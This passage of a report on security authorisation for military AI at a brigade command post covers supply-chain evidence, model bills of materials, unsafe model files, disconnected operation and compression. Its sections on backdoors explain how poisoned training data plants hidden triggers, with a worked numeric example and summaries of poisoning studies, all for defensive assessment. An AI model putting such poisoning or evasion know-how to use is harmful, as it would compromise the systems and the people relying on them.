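Whether to include the receivers around the brigade's area is harder to decide. Leaving them outside the boundary makes the package smaller, and the owner can authorise the server sooner. But the classifier depends on them more than on almost anything inside the boundary. A firmware update that changes how a receiver filters signals changes every snippet the classifier gets from it, and accuracy may fall even though nothing on the server has changed.

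Wherever the boundary is drawn, the guide requires an interconnection security agreement with the owner of any outside system that the AI system interacts with. The signed agreement sets out the connection's technical requirements and protective controls, and includes a diagram. It is intended partly to stop the network's defenders from mistaking the AI system for an intruder. This is a risk because an assistant that contacts 200 devices every few minutes to collect logs behaves much like an attacker mapping the network.

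The hypothetical server would need agreements with the division, whose network it joins, and with the owners of the radios and receivers if those sit outside the boundary. The receiver agreement should require the owner to give notice before any firmware change, so that the classifier's team can retest. These agreements assume that both ends of the connection are friendly, so they do not cover the enemy's transmitter, whose signals also reach the server through the antenna.

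The guide omits zero trust, an approach that bears directly on connections, in which a network checks every request for access, even one from a device already inside. It does so because zero trust protects data whether or not AI is involved, and the department handles it separately. CSIAC lists a July 2025 memorandum that set up an office and a chief officer for it. That reason is fair, but somebody still has to decide how the guide and zero trust fit together at the command post. Zero trust can confirm that a log line came from a particular switch, but if an intruder controls that switch, the identity check still succeeds and the assistant reads whatever the intruder wrote. Also, a vehicle that has had no link for three days cannot reach a distant identity service. A programme that satisfies the two sets of rules in separate documents could miss both problems.

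### The list of unresolved weaknesses

Every system has faults when it reaches the official, and the programme records them in a plan of action and milestones (POA&M), a tracked list of weaknesses with the planned remedy for each. If a scan of the host finds a serious flaw that engineers cannot fix before deployment, then under the guide the official must either refuse the ATO or justify the deployment in the POA&M. Missing evidence is also listed there, and the official may then grant only a conditional authorisation. The POA&M must also include any decision not to monitor an AI system, with reasons.

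The list works well for faults that can be patched, such as an out-of-date operating system, which can be listed one month and removed the next. Many weaknesses in a model have no patch. An entry such as "The classifier labels some shaped jamming signals as friendly" might stay open for the life of the system, because retraining on the known examples leaves others undiscovered. Vulnerability scanners will not help much either, because they look mainly for bad settings and published flaws in software products, and the weaknesses of one brigade's classifier are not published.

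An entry like that is still useful if the programme writes it so that someone can check it. For the invented server, it might say that shaped signals get past the classifier in 30% of trials, against a limit of 20%. It might also require an operator to compare the label with the direction of arrival for any strong new "friendly" signal until the next version, and the classifier's engineers to retest by 1 June. The official can then see how bad the problem is, and the brigade knows what to do about it in the meantime.

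Fixing the host can also impair the model, so the guide tells data scientists to retest the model after administrators repair a flaw in the infrastructure layer. A new graphics driver, for example, might round numbers slightly differently and flip the labels of signals close to the threshold. This retesting reduces the work saved by assessing the model and host separately. Twelve versions of the classifier on three types of server make 36 combinations, and the programme can skip testing most of them only if it has reason to think the servers behave alike.

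### Who owns a failure caused by interference

According to the Department of Defense guide, authorising officials "are not responsible for model performance", although performance figures should inform their decisions. This arrangement is workable for a chatbot that drafts travel claims, but it becomes difficult when an enemy causes the poor performance.

Suppose an enemy jammer's shaped signal gets past the hypothetical classifier, and the brigade loses a relay for six hours before anyone investigates. The authorising official can truthfully say that nobody broke in and every control worked. The programme manager can truthfully cite a contract test in which the classifier got 95% of recorded signals right. The testers can truthfully say that they were never asked to try that waveform, and the commander that the system arrived with an approval.

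The guide supports treating the shaped signal as either a security matter or a performance matter. It lists 23 threats to an AI system in use, including evasion of the model, floods of junk data and access through the physical environment. On that basis the shaped signal is a security threat, and security risk belongs to the authorising official. But the direct measure of resistance to evasion is how often the model gets shaped signals right, which is a performance figure. If a faulty generator had caused the interference, it would have been purely a performance matter, and the staff at the command post may never learn whether the cause was a fault or an attack.

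The guide offers one set of remedies for all 23 threats: configuration control, identification, cryptography, contingency planning, scanning and monitoring. Several of these would keep an intruder away from the classifier, and the last three might help staff notice or survive a failure, but none changes how the classifier responds to a signal received by antenna. The guide does call for testing AI in a representative contested environment, in a passage on supply-chain threats, but it also says there is no single answer to what security evidence is sufficient.

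Older rules provide some help. A memorandum from the Department of Defense (2020) held people at every level accountable for the cyber risks they accept, and required authorising officials and programme managers to coordinate such decisions with cyber forces and the affected operational authorities. The 2022 RMF instruction absorbed it. Instruction 5000.90, also from the Department of Defense (2020), makes programme managers and the officials above them responsible for managing cybersecurity risk in acquisition. A risk recorded as a cyber risk therefore has owners, but interference with a classifier may never be recorded as one.

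Making the authorising official answerable for performance would probably be a mistake, because officials who can't judge a miss rate would either sign whatever the supplier gave them or refuse everything. It would be better to keep the two responsibilities separate and add one page to the package stating how often the model fails under the interference described in the requirements. The authorising official would sign for the chance that an attacker can bring about those conditions, and the commander who will use the system, or that commander's representative, would sign for the failure rate. The guide doesn't call for such a page, but nothing in it prevents adding one. For models that read only friendly documents in a data centre, the page would be short or unnecessary.

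### NIST's overlays for AI systems

NIST has been working on an overlay that covers the same controls in more detail. An overlay adapts a standard set of controls to one kind of system by adding some, changing others and explaining how they apply. In January, NIST (2026) published an annotated outline of an overlay for "predictive" AI, which includes the emission classifier. The outline explains 11 sample controls and lists the stage of the model's life at which each applies and the attacks it addresses, whereas the Defense Department's guide mostly gives a control's name and a tick.

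NIST's explanations are often helpful. For least privilege, NIST suggests giving the training process, the running model and the monitoring software separate identities, each with access only to the data it needs. For impact analysis, it warns that a minor configuration change could significantly alter a model's behaviour, which is the same problem as with the graphics driver.

One of NIST's sample controls, quality metrics (SA-15(1)), bears directly on the ownership question. NIST expects an organisation to deploy a model only once it meets the organisation's own measures, which can include resilience against known types of attack. This makes a performance threshold a security control, so an assessor can check whether the model meets it and an official can see if it doesn't. The Defense Department's tables omit this control, and the invented programme would do well to add it. NIST supplies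 no numerical thresholds, so the programme would take them from its requirements.

The outline is a poor fit in other respects. It assumes a moderate-impact system, whereas the invented server rates high for confidentiality and integrity. Its two worked cases are predicting when machinery will need maintenance and screening job applicants, who have an incentive to fool the model but cannot jam it.

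It is also still an outline. NIST first aimed to release a public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it moved the target to the third quarter of that fiscal year, which ended in June, with final versions to follow in 2027. The January outline was still the newest text available when NIST last updated the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, on 20 October 2026. That update renamed the project because an executive order of 29 September requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The page lists a separate overlay for language-model assistants but has no text for it, so there is nothing yet to apply to the log reader. In the defence act for fiscal 2026, Congress also told the Pentagon to produce its own security framework for the AI it buys, according to Mondaq's *NIST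 Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*.

### The package for the invented server

The table below is an invented example of what the programme could assemble from those pieces. The last row is the addition suggested above.

| Item | Contents | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Server, operating system, containers, both models, emitter library; receivers outside | Receiver changes can degrade the classifier |
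| Categorisation | Confidentiality high, integrity high, availability moderate | Availability rating relies on trained soldiers |
| Host assessment | Scan results, configuration checks, access tests | Covers the server as it was on one date |
| Classifier evidence | Source, training background, fingerprint, results on recorded and shaped signals | Few recordings from the area of operations |
| Assistant evidence | Source, fingerprint, access limits, results with planted log text | Supplier discloses little about training data |
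| Interconnection agreements | Division network, radios, receivers | Bind friendly owners only |
| Unresolved weaknesses | Nine entries, two of them about the classifier | The two classifier entries may never close |
| Interference statement | Failure rate under the stated interference, with two signatures | Valid only for the waveforms tested |

The two rows of model evidence will probably take the longest to fill. The programme can scan its own server in an afternoon, but for the assistant, and perhaps for the classifier, it depends on what a supplier knows about the model's training data and is willing to share.

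## Checking where the model and its data came from

The assessor of the hypothetical command-post server has two files of weights and whatever documentation the suppliers chose to provide. The assessor can fairly easily establish who issued each file and whether anyone has changed it since, but mostly has to take the supplier's word about the training data. Hidden behaviour that someone planted during training is even harder to detect, and no routine test can rule it out.

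### Bills of materials and model cards

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is an inventory of the components in a program and the components inside those. When someone discovers a flaw in a common software library, a program's owner can check the inventory to see whether the program uses that library. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and 17 partner organisations, lists the fields that every SBOM should have. These fields apply to AI software too, but CISA left out fields that only AI needs.

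The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) had published those in May, as voluntary guidance. Its fields for a model include the producer, a fingerprint of the weights, the training, known weaknesses and lineage, meaning the earlier models from which developers made this one. Part of an inventory for the invented server might look like this:

| Field | Emission classifier | Log-reading assistant | What the assessor can do |
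|---|---|---|---|
| Producer | Army programme office | Commercial supplier | Check the signature |
| Fingerprint | Recorded | Recorded | Recompute it |
| Lineage | Trained from scratch | Adapted from another company's open model | Compare the weights with the parent's |
| Training data | 400,000 recordings from three contractors | "Public web text and licensed material" | Sample the recordings; ask about the text |
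| Known weaknesses | Unreliable near two types of phone mast | "May make errors" | Test |

A digital signature on the inventory shows that nobody edited the entries after signing, but the person who filled it in may have got them wrong. CISA wants authors to mark missing information as unknown, and writing "unknown" beside the assistant's training data would help an assessor more than the vague phrase in the table.

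Suppliers also write model cards, which briefly describe what a model is for, how it was trained, how it scored and where it fails. A data card does the same for a dataset. For the classifier, a good data card could show that every recording came from one desert range in summer, which no scan of the server would uncover. Both cards rely on the supplier's own knowledge, and a supplier that doesn't know its data has been poisoned will describe it as clean.

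### Signed weights and unsafe files

A digital signature adds to the fingerprint by showing who issued the file. The supplier signs the file of weights with a secret key, and anyone who holds the matching public key can check the signature. This protects the weights on their way to the brigade, including when someone carries them on a disk from one network to another. Like the fingerprint, it does not protect against an attacker who had already tampered with the training data.

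The model file itself can also be dangerous. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025), part of the annual defence act, starts its list of AI threats with "model serialization attacks". Serialization means saving a model to a file. Some formats, notably Python's pickle, can store instructions as well as numbers, and the computer may run those instructions when it opens the file. An engineer who loads such a file to inspect the model may therefore run an attacker's program.

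Newer formats such as safetensors hold only numbers and their labels. Scanners can search a pickle file for suspicious commands, but an attacker can disguise them, so it is simpler for the programme to refuse pickle files or convert them to a newer format on an isolated machine. Conversion removes the commands but copies every weight exactly, so a backdoor in the weights survives.

### Why a vulnerability scanner misses a backdoor

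A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. It is stored in the model's weights, the numbers the program uses in its calculations. Vulnerability scanners miss it because they look for bad settings and published flaws, and the code that runs the model works correctly.

Tampering with training data can be hard to detect, even in the simple classifier from the first section, whose 2,000 weights are each 0.05 or −0.05. Suppose 100 of the numbers it reads describe a slice of the radio band that none of the test recordings use, so they are always zero in testing. An attacker tampers with the training data so that the weights for all 100 are −0.05. Every test score stays the same. But a jammer that also puts a signal of strength 0.5 into that slice lowers its score by 100 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the classifier labels it "friendly" if its score would otherwise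 have been below 2.5.

Each of the 100 weights is the same size as the rest. In a model this simple, an engineer might still notice that a whole slice of the band counts in favour of "friendly". In a real network, a trigger's effect can be spread over millions of weights in many layers, where no engineer would spot it.

### How few poisoned documents it takes

Until recently, researchers mostly described poisoning by the share of the training data an attacker controlled. That was reassuring for large models, because even 0.1% of their data is an enormous amount of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether poisoning depends on that share by training 72 language models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

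The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, and the attack succeeded if the trained model wrote normally until the phrase appeared and then produced gibberish. A hundred documents were not enough. With 250, the attack worked at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text of the 13-billion-parameter model.

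Percentages in a supplier's paperwork therefore mean little. If a supplier reports that 99.99% of a model's 260 billion training tokens (words or parts of words) came from trusted sources, the other 0.01% is still 26 million tokens, about 60 times the number in the 250 documents. Reading samples doesn't help much either. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, there are 260 million documents, and an auditor who reads 10,000 at random has about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250.

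Gibberish is easy to teach and easy to notice, so this result doesn't show that 250 documents could make the brigade's assistant dismiss an intrusion as routine. Souly and colleagues also tested a more harmful backdoor. They fine-tuned finished models, or trained them further on a smaller dataset, so that a trigger made the models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data. It isn't known whether the same number is enough for the much larger commercial models, and the attacker still has to get the documents past the supplier's filters.

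### When clean data strengthens the poison

A programme that dilutes a suspect batch of data with good data can create a backdoor, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*.

In their main experiment, the researchers told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. They then mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 clean ones written for other users. A copy fine-tuned on this mix answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Training longer on the poisoned lists alone had no such effect, and training on 20 times as many produced German in at most 4% of answers.

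Their explanation is a simple regression model, and a stripped-down version of it fits in two equations. Let *a* be how strongly the fine-tuned model connects German with the task of listing numbers, and *b* how strongly it connects German with the name Michael. Every poisoned example has both the task and the name, so training only requires

*a* + *b* = 1

and many splits will do. Training tends to put most of the weight on *a*, which has no effect when someone asks Michael's assistant for a story, because a story isn't a list of numbers. The clean examples have the task without the name and without any influence from German, so they require

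*a* = 0

That leaves *b* = 1, and the name alone now sets off the behaviour.

A small image classifier, the model in the study most like the brigade's emission classifier, behaved the same way. The poisoned images were handwritten digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner and the false label "7". With 500 of these in the training data, the model classified 9.8% of other digits with the patch as "7". After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4 without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5%.

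These are small models, and the effect requires a trigger, a minimum number of poisoned examples, and clean data that resembles the poisoned data in task and format. A library of radio recordings would easily meet the last condition because all the recordings are of the same kind. If three contractors supply recordings and the programme tests each batch by training a trial classifier on it, a poisoned batch could pass and still create a backdoor in the model trained on the combined library, so the programme has to test that model.

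### Looking for a backdoor

Filtering the data catches crude poisoning, such as a thousand recordings with the wrong label. It would not have caught the lists of numbers. Clarke and colleagues had already discarded any response that was not a plain list of integers, and the remaining lists still passed on the German.

Testers can instead try to set off the backdoor in the finished model, but there are too many possible triggers to try them all. A trigger made of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000 has 125 trillion possible forms, and trying them all at a thousand a second would take about 4,000 years. Testers also can't rely on near misses to reveal the backdoor, because when Souly and colleagues gave their poisoned models phrases that resembled the trigger, the models mostly behaved normally.

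Other methods examine the model's weights or internal activity and try to infer the trigger for a backdoor. They need access to the weights, which many suppliers refuse to give. Researchers usually test these methods on backdoors they planted themselves, so a good score is weaker evidence that they would work against an enemy who has read the same papers and designed a backdoor to evade them.

Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues tried this for at least 1,700 steps on a model with a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. The backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that varied with how they had inserted the poison. This doesn't contradict the experiments with Michael, because those mixed in the clean data from the start. A programme therefore shouldn't assume that more clean data will fix a suspect model, and should measure the result.

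The emission classifier is small enough to train several times, which allows a more practical check. The programme could train three extra versions, each without one contractor's recordings, and compare their labels. If only one contractor's data is poisoned, the version trained without that data should label the input differently from the others when the trigger appears. The labels will also differ for harmless reasons, and the method fails if the poison came from a source all three contractors used. The method is not feasible for the language model, which the brigade could not afford to train even once.

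An enemy can also plant text in documents that a language model looks up while it runs, which no check on the training data would reveal.

### What the 2026 defence act requires

Section 1512 of the act, which became law on 18 December 2025, gave the Defense Department 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to develop and implement a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity. The policy must cover tampering with models, supply-chain attacks and the other threats Congress listed, and set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring AI systems. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline. A separate report to Congress on the department's existing practices, including the risk from unauthorised AI software, was due on 31 August. Until a programme receives the new policy, the 2025 tailoring guide remains its most detailed source on model evidence.

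U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) places more direct demands on contractors. It requires the department to write a security framework for the AI it acquires and then put the resulting practices into its contract rules. The framework must address data poisoning, tampering, theft and insider threats. It covers the source code, weights, training data and methods as well as the finished product, and it applies to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts the AI under a contract with the department. For the most capable systems, the strictest requirements should give protection similar to that of national security systems.

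Congress asked for these assets to be protected, but not for suppliers to disclose them, so a supplier could presumably comply in full and still refuse to show an assessor its training data. The department must also weigh the benefits of any requirement against any slowdown in AI development. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) points out that Congress set no deadline for the framework, only for a progress update, also due on 16 June.

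A third provision, Section 1532, makes lineage a legal question by banning certain foreign AI from the department, but summaries of the ban differ. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, describes a ban on models from DeepSeek and from companies linked to its funder, with the secretary told to consider restrictions on others. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the ban also covers systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. If the assistant's parent were a Chinese open model from another company, whether the brigade may use the assistant could depend on which summary is right. The programme needs a lawyer to read the statute and an inventory that names the parent model.

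### Contractor audits on hold

Congress wanted the section 1513 framework to extend existing schemes as far as feasible, and it named the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Under this programme, which started in November 2025, contractors show that they protect sensitive unclassified information. Its second phase was due to introduce audits by outside assessors on 10 November 2026. On 13 July the department suspended that phase and ordered a 60-day review.

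The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, attributed the change to prohibitive costs for small businesses and too few assessors to meet the November deadline, according to *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (Lopez, 2026). *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* (Stone, 2026) reports that suppliers had told Reuters compliance cost them hundreds of thousands of dollars. The assessors, who have an obvious interest, asked how the department would now prove that contractors follow the rules. Davies conceded that this "is something that we need to resolve for", according to *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026).

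For now, contractors assess themselves against the existing NIST standard, and the government checks a selection. Lawyers disagree about how much discretion the department still has. Holland & Knight (2026) advise that it may still require an outside assessment as a condition of a contract, while Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) tell clients to expect amendments that remove such requirements. According to *CMMC Pause*, a summary of news coverage by the security vendor Hive Systems, the review's options by late October included a narrower restart of the second phase, but the department had approved none of them.

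Section 1513 remains in force despite the halt, so the department can still write AI security requirements into its contracts. But at least for a while, it has lost the independent auditors who might have checked that suppliers comply. Self-assessment is a poor substitute because a supplier whose training data has been poisoned probably doesn't know it.

Still, the lack of outside audits matters less for the invented server than it might seem. The audits assess whether a contractor keeps sensitive information from leaking, whereas poisoning involves harmful material getting into the training data. Davies complained that CMMC did nothing to make a factory's production line more resilient, and much the same could be true of the process that trains a model. An auditor could have checked who was able to change the contractors' recordings, but not whether anyone had corrupted them. The first check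 is still useful, and the programme can write it into its own contracts without waiting for CMMC.

### Depending on one supplier

Many commercial suppliers withhold their weights and let customers use the model only over a network. The customer then has no file to fingerprint, and the supplier can change the model without changing its name. A contract can require notice of changes and a fixed version. The customer can also record the model's answers to a set of test questions and repeat the questions every week. If an update alters 2% of answers, a set of 200 questions has a 98% chance of catching at least one change (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). The test works best with the model's deliberate randomness switched off, and it shows only that something changed.

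The hypothetical assistant has to run on the brigade's own server, so its supplier must hand over the weights in some form, perhaps encrypted. The brigade can then confirm that the file hasn't changed since last month. If the contract forbids opening the file, nobody outside the company can check it for a backdoor, and the package should record that as an unresolved weakness.

A supplier can also disappear, or the department can drop it, as it dropped Anthropic after the two disagreed over which uses of Claude the contract should permit. The department labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", a term that normally suggests an enemy might tamper with a product. But the reported disagreement was over uses, so the label is not evidence of whether the weights are sound. Whoever was right, a programme office has to replace the model with one that has a different lineage, different training data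 and its own unknowns.

The brigade could prepare by keeping a second assistant from a different supplier, already assessed and stored on the server. At the invented figure of 40 staff hours, the extra assessment is a small burden compared with losing the only assistant during an operation. The contract should also let the brigade keep running the old weights for a time after the supplier leaves. The programme should check how the software enforces its licence, because an assistant that has to contact the supplier's licence server every 48 hours will stop working on the third day without a link.

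## Keeping the software useful when communications are degraded or cut

Software can depend on a distant computer without anyone in the command post noticing until the link drops. Licence checks, logins and map downloads can all create this dependency, as can the model itself in many commercial products. An assessor has to find these dependencies and judge what the staff could still do without the link.

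### Cloud, local server or device

| Where the model runs | What stops when the link fails | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Distant data centre | Everything | Needs constant transmission |
| Server in the command post | Updates and outside data | Limited computing power, heat, risk of capture |
| The receiver or tablet itself | Updates and data from other devices | Smallest model, many copies to update |

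Suppose the invented command post has a satellite link that carries 256 kilobits a second. The raw data from a single receiver would need 2,500 times that capacity, so the emission classifier cannot run in a distant cloud. The log-reading assistant could run there, because sending an hour of logs (5,000 lines of 200 bytes each) would take only 31 seconds. But the staff need the assistant most when a relay has failed, and the same failure may have cut them off from the cloud.

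Distance also adds delay. A geostationary satellite orbits about 36,000 km up, and a question and its answer each have to travel up and back down. That is roughly 144,000 km, or almost half a second at the speed of light. This delay matters little in a chat, but querying 40 of the brigade's devices one after another from a cloud assistant would add about 20 seconds. Low-orbit satellites, such as Starlink's, cut the delay to a small fraction of that.

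The programme could instead put a small classifier on each receiver, which would send a label of a few dozen bytes in place of the recording. The model would be weaker, and there would be dozens of copies that the enemy could capture.

The US Army is combining these options in Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a prototype that joins radios, servers, shared data and applications. NGC2 ran only on local equipment in its first exercise, Ivy Sting 1, and both locally and in the cloud in the second, according to Anduril's *How NGC2 Is Expanding the Battlefield Network at Ivy Sting 2* (2025). Anduril supplies much of the software, so its claim that data "flowed seamlessly" between the two is not independent. Lawrence's *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the Army was issuing the corps servers that process data in forward positions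 and also have cloud access.

When software runs partly on a local server and partly in the cloud, the assessor has to find out which functions still work without the cloud. The application may open normally and then fail at the user's first question because one step still runs in the cloud. The simplest check is to disconnect the example server from the network for the full 72 hours in its requirement while staff do their ordinary work. An hour is too short because stored logins and licences often last a day or more.

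### The cost of transmitting

Even a working link can be dangerous to use because its signals can help an enemy find a command post. In DefenseScoop's *Back from Ukraine support mission*, First Lieutenant Forrest Ansell, a US Army signal officer who had advised Ukraine's forces, said that every radio signal, antenna, cable on the ground and warm generator carries a risk of detection and attack within minutes. Soldiers testing NGC2 reported that taking down a command post could still take 30 minutes.

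Running the model locally reduces transmissions but not the heat the equipment gives off. Ukrainian units had local firms make thermal covers for their Starlink terminals because the terminals' heat exposed their positions. They were still losing more than 300 terminals and 3,000 handheld radios a month, according to Captain Josiah Turner. An assessor should therefore assume some outages will last until a replacement terminal arrives, which could take far longer than waiting for a jammer to move.

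Badly designed software makes detection easier. Many programs retry a lost connection every few seconds. Retrying every five seconds produces 4,320 attempts in six hours, and each one may switch on the transmitter. The server needs a silent mode that blocks all of them. A tester should check this mode with a nearby radio receiver, because an on-screen setting is weak evidence that the antenna has stopped transmitting.

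### Moving a model over a slow link

The time to send a file is

*t* = 8*S* / (*R* × *u*)

where *S* is the file size in bytes, *R* the link's speed in bits per second, and *u* the fraction of the time that the link is up. A model of 8 gigabytes is 64 billion bits. At 256 kilobits a second it takes 250,000 seconds, or about 69 hours. If the link is up 40% of the time, the transfer takes about 7 days. If the brigade also reserves three-quarters of the capacity for orders and reports, it takes 29 days, and a model that the supplier replaces every month is nearly obsolete on arrival.

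Engineers can avoid most of this by sending an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes how a larger model behaves. An 80-megabyte adapter takes about 42 minutes to send over an unbroken link. The adapter works properly only with the exact base model engineers trained it for, so the supplier has to know which version each brigade holds.

Interruptions can matter more than speed. If the link never stays up for more than 20 minutes and the transfer restarts from the beginning after each break, the adapter will never arrive. The sender should split the file into pieces of about a megabyte, which take 31 seconds each to send, and resend only the missing ones. The server should keep running the old version until it has checked the fingerprint of the complete new file.

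A courier is often faster than the link. Delivering the 8-gigabyte model on a disk by a two-hour drive moves data at about 9 megabits a second, 35 times the link's speed. The trip puts a vehicle and its crew at risk, and the server still has to check the file's signature.

### Patches, threat updates and monitoring data

Faster software production at home moves the delay to this last stretch. Leo Garciga, then the Army's chief information officer, said in Federal News Network's *DoD Modernization Exchange 2026* (2026) that one approved Army software pipeline had cut delivery time from 30–45 days to about a week. Another pipeline delivers cyber-defence code daily. With the link up 40% of the time and a quarter of its capacity free, the hypothetical command post can receive about 276 megabytes a day, so a daily 500-megabyte patch would put it further behind each day.

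The programme therefore needs to decide in advance the order in which to send updates. Notices of stolen accounts and new threats should go first because they are tiny and urgent, followed by security fixes. Adapters can wait for a quiet period, and whole models can go by courier. The authorising official should also expect known flaws to stay unpatched longer at the brigade than in a data centre. The brigade could not meet a three-day deadline for every serious patch, even if the deadline would look strict in the authorisation package.

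Threat updates can be sent quickly over a slow link if they are text. A description of a new enemy radar's frequencies and pulse timing might fill 5 kilobytes, which takes less than a fifth of a second to send. However, the classifier cannot use this text and would need retraining on recordings of the radar. Until then, engineers can add a simple rule alongside the model to label signals that match the description. Testers have to check the rule too, because one that is too broad would label civilian signals as the enemy radar.

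Monitoring data has to travel the other way, so the brigade must transmit to send it. One second of raw recording is as big as the adapter, but the brigade can send daily counts of how many signals got each label, how many came out "unknown", and how often an operator corrected the classifier. From a jump in the "unknown" count, engineers would know that something had changed but not what. To find out what changed, they need recordings of the odd cases, which the server can store for the next courier.

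Engineers at home may therefore not learn that the classifier is failing until a week or more after the failure begins. The brigade's staff need to see the same counts on their own screen and have the authority to switch the classifier off without asking.

### Logging in without a central server

On an office network, a central identity service checks each login. When a local server has no link to that service, it can rely on signed digital passes. The central service issues each soldier a pass with an expiry time, and the local server checks the signature without contacting anyone.

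Choosing how long a pass should last is difficult. An enemy who captures an unlocked tablet could use a 72-hour pass until it expires on any server where the loss has not been recorded, but with eight-hour passes, staff at a command post that is cut off would be locked out before the end of the first day. Putting a small identity service in the command post, with a copy of the brigade's accounts, is usually better because it can renew short passes and cancel stolen ones locally.

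But an intruder who takes over that local service can then grant access to anyone, so the division has to limit what the brigade's credentials can access elsewhere. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, director of the Defense Information Systems Agency, described a similar limit for data (Harper, 2026, *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization*). A corps commander may accept a risk within the corps, but data returning to SIPRNet must first pass through a security device. Stanton added that a command could not run such a complicated zero-trust network without training developed alongside it.

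Expiry times also depend on a correct clock. A server that loses satellite navigation can keep time to within a few seconds over three days, which is good enough. Spoofing is worse because a false date could make every valid pass look expired or an expired one look current, so the server should reject sudden jumps in time.

Access checks also have to suit people in combat. An early version of the NGC2 tablet software required troops to type long passwords repeatedly while wearing gloves in moving vehicles, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Commanders pressed the suppliers to redesign it so that soldiers log in once. The change is sensible, but it makes a captured tablet more useful to the enemy, so it is more important to be able to cancel access quickly and locally.

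### Shrinking the model to fit

A server in a vehicle has less memory and power than a data centre, so engineers often compress the model. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. A language model with 8 billion weights takes 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each, 8 gigabytes at 8 bits, and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. The 4-bit version would also cross the invented link in about 35 hours, compared with 69 for the 8-bit version. Pruning removes weights that seem to matter little. In distillation, engineers train a smaller model to copy a larger one's answers.

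Quantisation works by rounding. Suppose the 2,000 weights in the classifier from the first section now lie between −0.08 and 0.07, and engineers round each to the nearest 0.01. Each weight then has 16 possible values, which fit in 4 bits. The typical rounding error is about 0.003. If the numbers in a radio snippet are about 1 in size and the errors are unrelated to them, rounding changes the classifier's total by about 0.003 × √2,000, or 0.13.

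A snippet that scored 0.8 for "jammer" keeps its label, while one that scored 0.1 has roughly a one in five chance of being relabelled "friendly". The changes therefore mainly affect signals that the model had already classified with low confidence, which are likely to include faint signals, unfamiliar radios and signals that an enemy has shaped to be misclassified.

A compressed classifier can get much worse at recognising one type of emitter while its average accuracy barely changes. Suppose the original classifier gets 9,500 of 10,000 test recordings right and the compressed one gets 9,480, a loss of 0.2 percentage points. If all 20 new errors involve one enemy jammer with only 40 recordings in the test set, the classifier may have gone from recognising 38 of them to recognising 18. The loss of 20 could also be the difference between 300 new errors and 280 new successes, in which case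 the two models disagree on at least 580 recordings. Testers should count the changed labels for each type of emitter.

Compressing a model can make it more or less robust to attack. An attack tuned to the original model may fail against the compressed one, so a test with old attack signals could make the compressed model look safer than it is. Testers should tune their attacks to the compressed version, as an enemy with a captured server would. Rounding a model's weights to compress it could also activate a backdoor, because an attacker who knows the rounding method can try to choose weights that make the model behave well until they are rounded.

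DoD Manual 5000.101 (DoD, 2024) requires operational testers to consider how compression or conversion affects a model when it moves between platforms. The manual does not limit how much accuracy a model may lose, and it excludes generative AI, so it covers the invented classifier but not the assistant. A programme should test both anyway, on the hardware that will run them. It should also record the compressed file's fingerprint, which differs from the original's. Because compression shifts the scores, the programme should reset the threshold for "unknown" as well.

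### When the link is only half broken

Fallback is easiest to design for a link that has clearly failed. The US Army encountered a harder case in April and May 2026, when it attacked the network of its own 4th Infantry Division in an exercise called Ivy Mass. Eleven cyber teams and a dozen high-powered jammers took part, according to Breaking Defense's *Inside the Army’s efforts to jam its own forces*. The interference was real, except that domestic restrictions forced them to use devices that imitated GPS interference.

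The attackers did best when they jammed the division only partially. Soldiers who knew they were under attack turned on their sensing equipment, while those who thought the network was malfunctioning spent their time troubleshooting it. Lieutenant Colonel John Brasher, who commanded the opposing force, said a complete shutdown would have been less useful because a brigade eventually finds a way around it.

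If software switches to its local mode only when the link is completely dead, an enemy can keep it from switching by degrading the link without cutting it. The server should monitor delays and lost data, and switch when, say, a fifth of its messages have been failing for a minute. It should switch back only after the link has been good for perhaps ten minutes, so that random jamming doesn't make it switch back and forth repeatedly. The warning should prompt a check, with a message such as "Link degraded since 14:10. Cause unknown. Check for jamming." Developers are working on NGC2 algorithms to distinguish jamming from ordinary faults, but these will make mistakes too, and confidently labeling jamming an "equipment fault" would help the enemy.

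### Missing and old inputs

A model usually produces an answer even when its inputs are incomplete. The U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* identifies this as a challenge for AI in forward positions, where models are only as good as the data they can take in.

| Problem | What the software does | What the display shows |
|---|---|---|
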